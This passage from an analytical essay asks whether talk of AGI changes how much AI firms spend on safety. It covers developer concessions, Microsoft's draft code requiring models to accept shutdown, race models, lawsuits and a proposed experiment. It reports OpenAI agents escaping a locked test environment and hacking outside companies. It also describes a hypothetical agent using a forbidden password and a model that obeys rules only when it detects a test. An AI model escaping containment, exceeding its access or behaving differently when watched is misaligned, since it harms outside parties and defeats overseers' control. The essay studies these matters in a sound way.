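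Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is stronger evidence, because holding its position plainly hurt the company. According to Nolan, Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic has kept its position through months of litigation, in which it won in a district court in August and lost before an appeals panel in September. The dispute shows that Anthropic will accept harm to its business to keep some limits, but not that it would delay a model. The index's reviewers also criticised other parts of its military work.

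OpenAI's pause in August matters because it affected training, where developers are most reluctant to make concessions, even if it covered only some of the company's frontier work. Anthropic saw no need to pause at the time. The value of OpenAI's pause depends on how long it lasted and what the company changed before resuming.

The table covers the same two questions for five developers that have published safety frameworks. The second column combines the news reports with progress noted in the index, and the third gives a weakness that the index's reviewers identified.

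| Developer | What it has given up or opened up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Limited the release of Mythos and refused some military uses | Dropped its firm commitment to pause |
| OpenAI | Paused some training and allows broad outside testing | Leaders can overrule the safety group |
| Google DeepMind | Extended its framework to misalignment and to models used only inside the company | No clear body that can stop a launch independently |
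| Meta | Pays outsiders who find flaws, including some that could lead to catastrophe | No system for auditing its framework |
| xAI | Nothing noted | Crossing a danger threshold triggers no set decision about release |

Google DeepMind and Meta may have delayed models without announcing it, and a developer that talks less about its sacrifices will look worse in this section. But any company that wants credit for a delay can publish the planned release date and the test result that led to the delay.

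Outside evaluators could answer many of these questions. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access similar to its own risk teams', to verify safety practices and report incidents. They could find out how much computing power a safety team requested and received, which nobody could do for OpenAI's Superalignment team. Their value will depend on who pays them and whether they can publish unfavourable findings without Anthropic's permission.

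The resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, suggests why inside access matters. He left in September 2026, four months after joining and two months before he would have received his first shares. Huxiu reports that he accused two developers of gambling with people's lives but called Anthropic by far the most responsible company in the field. He gave up a lot of money to say so, which makes his sincerity hard to doubt. But he had been there only four months, and an evaluator with access to internal records could show whether he was right.

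### A test case from Microsoft

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules to finish it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

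The code so far does badly on the five questions for telling ceremonial from substantive adoption. It can't have changed a model that Microsoft didn't train on it, and the only resource it has used so far is the time people spent writing it. The same would be true of any new policy, however sincere. The draft also governs how models behave, so it doesn't specify who at Microsoft could stop the release of a model that broke the code.

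The code has one advantage over most statements of principle, because obeying it should visibly lower an agent's measured performance. Suppose an agent finishes 90 of 100 office tasks, five of them by using a password it was not supposed to use. An agent that followed the code would finish 85. Microsoft would have to sell a product that looked worse on a common measure, and a competitor could advertise the difference.

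Outside testers could check this in 2027 by giving Microsoft's old and new models the same tasks, including some that can't be done within the rules, and by trying to shut the models down halfway through. The tasks would need to look real, since a model that recognised a test might follow the code only during tests. If the new models more often admitted failing the tasks that can't be done within the rules, and Microsoft released them anyway, the code would have changed something that customers were paying for. Comparing the two versions of the code would also show if Microsoft had softened the rule about failing once it saw the scores.

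## Does AGI talk change what firms spend on safety?

Microsoft published its draft code in September 2026, the same month that the leaders of four large AI developers backed slower AI development. The timing doesn't show whether Microsoft was responding to talk about powerful AI or to customers, lawyers and that summer's security incidents.

AGI talk might make firms hurry and neglect safety. It might instead alarm them into spending more on it, or lead them to make visible gestures instead of doing costly safety work. Or it might matter little compared with laws, lawsuits, customers and accidents. No known study has tested these four explanations against one another, but researchers have examined some of the premises behind each.

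### Urgency could crowd safety out

AGI talk harms safety if the first firm to build AGI gains far more than the second, safety work slows a firm down, and the talk convinces firms that AGI is near. If so, firms that hear more of this talk should spend a smaller share of their budgets on safety and delay fewer launches.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the first two premises into a mathematical model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

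A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a competitor's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, all the teams end up choosing

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

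Suppose five teams start at *s* = 0.5, with *µ* and *e* both equal to 1. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by 0.005. The cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the one case in five where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.002. The gain is larger than the loss, so every team has a reason to cut. They stop at *s* = 0.2, where the gain and the loss are both 0.002 and the chance of disaster is 80%, whereas two teams in the same position would have stayed at *s* = 0.5.

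The table gives the chance of disaster for several cases, all with *µ* = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any team's capability | Every team knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

AGI talk could raise enmity by making a competitor's victory sound intolerable, or bring more teams into the race, though the model doesn't include such talk. Accurate news about competitors' progress would also add to the danger, because a leader who knows a competitor is close behind has more reason to take fewer safety precautions.

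The most doubtful premise is that AGI talk makes winning look more valuable without making disaster look more likely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low, but don't race if it is high. A firm that believed the more frightening AGI forecasts might therefore slow down. Fudenberg and Koh also found that a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it is safer for capabilities to be unknown. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, while firms that hold back over several years need to see that their competitors are doing the same.

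*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence on how people behave in such races. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff, but raised that player's risk of a setback after winning. Both preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

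In later, exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind tended to choose it more than players who were ahead. This fits the idea that telling executives they are falling behind makes them less careful. But the difference between players who were behind and those who were ahead was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Every pair also faced the same competition, so the experiment can't show that competition made players choose unsafe development more often than they would have alone.

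In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement which says each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its progress. The signatories know their employers well, but the statement also gives each company a reason not to act alone, so it is weaker evidence than a record of managers cutting a safety test short.

Unlike developers, adopters often bear the losses from their own safety failures directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competing firms that use the same provider's AI, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. The provider may spend too little, because its fees don't capture all the value of a safer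 model. The paper covers ordinary errors but not catastrophic risks. Within those limits, the result agrees with Bughin's finding that competitive pressure was associated with putting responsible AI into practice, and it suggests that urgency threatens safety more at developers than at travel agencies.

### Alarm could bring attention and money

The hopeful view is that executives who hear about powerful AI start to worry about what it could do, and so pay for safety. This view also assumes that concern about distant catastrophes doesn't displace concern about present harms. If so, safety budgets and delays should grow after executives hear AGI talk, and everyday checks shouldn't shrink.

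Many critics think that talk of human extinction takes money and attention away from harms such as biased decisions. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes this complaint and notes that some people who work on extinction risk dispute it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on attention in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with opening text, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

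Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers of these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. All three headline groups and the control group worried more about AI causing immediate harms than about extinction.

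This is good evidence against a large distraction effect among the public, but it may not hold for managers. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a manager with a fixed AI safety budget of $10 million who spends another $2 million on one kind has $2 million less for the other. Managers also hear the message for years, often from people selling something, whereas the participants read five headlines once. The message is usually different too, because vendors and consultancies mostly warn executives about competitors and seldom about extinction.

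Even genuine alarm may not lead to action. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on all developers to pause training their largest models for six months, and more than 30,000 people signed its letter. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that no developer paused, and attributes this to their lack of confidence that the others would follow. The letter could still have led some of them to spend more on testing, which would have been much harder for outsiders to see than a pause.

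The response was more dramatic on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the four companies as endorsing safety over growth, even at a cost. But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that each company could in theory have slowed its own models at any time, and lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. Even if the leaders' alarm is real, it may have little effect on budgets while those obstacles remain.

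### Gestures could replace costly work

A more cynical explanation is that AGI talk increases demand for signs that firms are responsible, and firms supply the cheapest ones they can. This assumes that boards, customers and journalists reward the safety measures they can see and can't easily check the others. If it is right, firms should produce more policies, committees and public statements after a wave of AGI talk, while testing, delays and the authority to stop projects stay the same or shrink.

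Suppose an insurer's directors read about AGI and ask what the company is doing about AI risk. Its managers could write a set of principles in a week, or they could have staff re-examine 2,000 old claims and compare the software's decisions with their own every month. The directors can read the principles in five minutes, but few of them could judge whether the comparison was any good. Managers who mainly want to reassure the board therefore have little reason to do the comparison.

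Kennedy and Fiss's hospital study supports part of this, since it linked fear of loss with less extensive implementation of total quality management (TQM). Much of the AGI talk aimed at executives warns of loss, so the safety programmes it prompts may be limited too. The analogy is imperfect because a hospital afraid of falling behind adopted TQM itself, whereas a firm afraid of falling behind on AI buys AI and may add the safety programme as an afterthought. That could make the programme even more limited, but nobody has measured this.

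Developers can also make statements that require no immediate sacrifice. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by Mowshowitz, points out that "Pacing the Frontier" asks the American government to help develop tools for slowing AI later, and doesn't ask for a slowdown now. OpenAI helped to write the petition and gave up nothing immediately. Felstead quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic gives up nothing by making that offer until the others agree. The offer may still be sincere, since a developer that stopped alone would mostly hand its lead to a competitor.

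Researchers have not shown that gestures replace costly safety work. If the insurer publishes principles and tests nothing, it may have tested nothing before either, and without the AGI talk it might have had neither principles nor tests. Principles can also lead to testing later. To show that gestures replace costly work, researchers would have to find such work that firms dropped or would otherwise have done. The AI Safety Index gives developers low grades for existential safety, but those grades don't show that firms replaced anything.

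### Law, customers and accidents could matter more

The last explanation is that AGI talk has little effect on safety spending. Firms pay for safety when unsafe products cost them money through fines, lawsuits, lost customers or accidents. If so, two firms with the same legal duties and the same customers should spend about the same, however much their chief executives talk about AGI.

A delay in European Union law offers a chance to test this. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, and some of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27 moved the duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. A bank that was testing its loan software only to meet the August deadline could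 now put off the work for 16 months. If many banks did so during a summer full of AGI talk, the law was probably driving their spending. If they carried on, they must have had other reasons, though some would have done so because finishing was cheaper.

American authorities have made it riskier for developers to promise safety without providing it. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after a similar suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards.

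These cases give developers a reason to spend more on the problems authorities are investigating, such as protecting children and vulnerable users. They don't necessarily encourage work on catastrophic risks, and a company's lawyers might even move money away from it. The cases also make empty safety claims riskier, so developers might make fewer token gestures. But a developer could respond by publishing less about its safety work, which would make outside checks harder.

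Antitrust law can also discourage safety investment, particularly when the investment is a delay that competitors agree on. Felstead explains that a company can pause on its own with little legal risk, because American antitrust law targets agreements between competitors. If several developers signed a formal agreement to pause, a court might treat it as a restriction of output, which courts normally condemn without weighing the benefits. A shared auditor that contracted with each company separately would be easier to defend. But a pause works best with firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, and those would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public.

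Six days after the leaders' statements of September 12, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they argue the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which made subscriptions less valuable. Amodei's essay had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies needn't wait for one. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself. They also cite the employees' July statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier.

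Whatever the court decides, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a joint slowdown. The talk created the legal risk here, which undercuts the idea that talk matters little compared with the law. Talk can also shape legislation. Altman told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI development. If warnings about AGI eventually led to a law requiring companies to test their models, the law would be the immediate cause of the extra spending, but the warnings would have contributed.

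Accidents have the clearest effect on record. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing for a second time after its agents escaped again. Before these escapes, years of talk about AGI had not led to a pause that OpenAI made public. Still, a company with no interest in AGI might have patched the hole and kept training, so earlier warnings may have affected how OpenAI interpreted the accident.

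### When spending doubles and its share halves

The same accounts can support both the fear that urgency crowds out safety spending and the hope that alarm increases it. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total AI budget | $100 million | $400 million |
| Safety spending | $10 million | $20 million |
| Safety's share of the budget | 10% | 5% |
| AI systems in use | 20 | 80 |
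| Safety spending per system | $500,000 | $250,000 |

Whether the larger total or the smaller share matters more depends on the kind of safety work. If the company has to test each system separately, each one now gets half as much testing. If most of the money builds one set of tests that works for all 80 systems, the larger total could make all of them safer.

Neither comparison shows what AGI talk did, because the company would have changed in some way without it. Suppose that, without the talk, it would have spent $150 million on AI in the second year, including $15 million on safety. The talk then added $5 million to safety spending but halved safety's share of the AI budget, because it added $250 million to the budget as a whole. Alarm and urgency could both have influenced the company's decisions.

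### A study that could separate the explanations

The effect of the September 12 statements on safety investment is hard to isolate. They came within nine hours on a single Saturday, which makes them easy to date, but they reached every firm at once, leaving no unexposed firms for comparison. They also came days after a researcher's widely reported resignation from Anthropic and less than a week before the antitrust suit, so a firm that tightened its controls in October could have been reacting to any of the three.

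Researchers could do better by creating the shock themselves. They might recruit 600 firms that already use AI in decisions about customers, half of them facing the postponed European duties. Each firm's directors would attend the same briefing on current models, the law and recent accidents, then an extra hour on one of three topics, assigned to firms at random. One group would hear AGI forecasts that stress competitors getting ahead, another would hear the same forecasts but with the stress on severe harm, and the third would hear about something unrelated, such as tax. Random assignment would make the firms in each group similar in size, wealth and enthusiasm for AI, which a comparison of firms that chose their own speakers could not guarantee.

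For the next 18 months, the researchers would record each firm's safety spending in dollars and as a share of its AI budget, the hours its staff spent on testing, and every launch it delayed, changed or dropped. They would count policies, committees and press releases separately. Because more spending might not make a firm's systems safer, outside testers who didn't know which briefing the firm had received would also try to make those systems fail.

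| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency crowds safety out | Firms that heard about competitors test less before launch and spend a smaller share on safety | They test as much as the tax group and keep the same share |
| Alarm brings money | Firms that heard about severe harm spend more and delay more launches | Their spending and delays match the tax group's, or they pay for work on remote risks by cutting everyday checks |
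| Gestures replace work | Both AGI groups publish more policies but do less testing than the tax group | Testing rises along with the policies, or soon after them |
| Outside pressure matters more | All three groups behave alike, but firms facing European duties differ from the rest | The groups differ a good deal even among firms with the same duties |

If the three groups behaved alike, one hour might have been too little to change directors' beliefs. To check, the researchers would need to ask directors, both before and after, when they expected AGI and what they feared from it. If those beliefs changed but spending didn't, that would be much stronger evidence that talk matters little. The comparison involving European duties would still be less reliable than the others, because the researchers can't assign those duties at random.

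There are too few developers for an experiment like this, but each could log how it uses its computing power each week. Researchers could then look for changes after Anthropic's June 4, 2026, call for a globally coordinated way to pause, after OpenAI's breach in July, and after September 12. They would also need to know where any extra computing for safety came from. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that can take it either from customers or from research on more capable models. Only the second choice delays those models, so a developer could raise the share of its computing used for safety without slowing down.

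The extra safety work may still be useful. In one of Gan's scenarios, moving computing from customers to safety early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within a percentage point of the result for the best tested rule that also cuts capability research. These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, and nobody has been able to measure that speed. The logs could at least show whether developers moved any computing to safety after their leaders' September statements, or only after their agents had broken into somebody else's computers.
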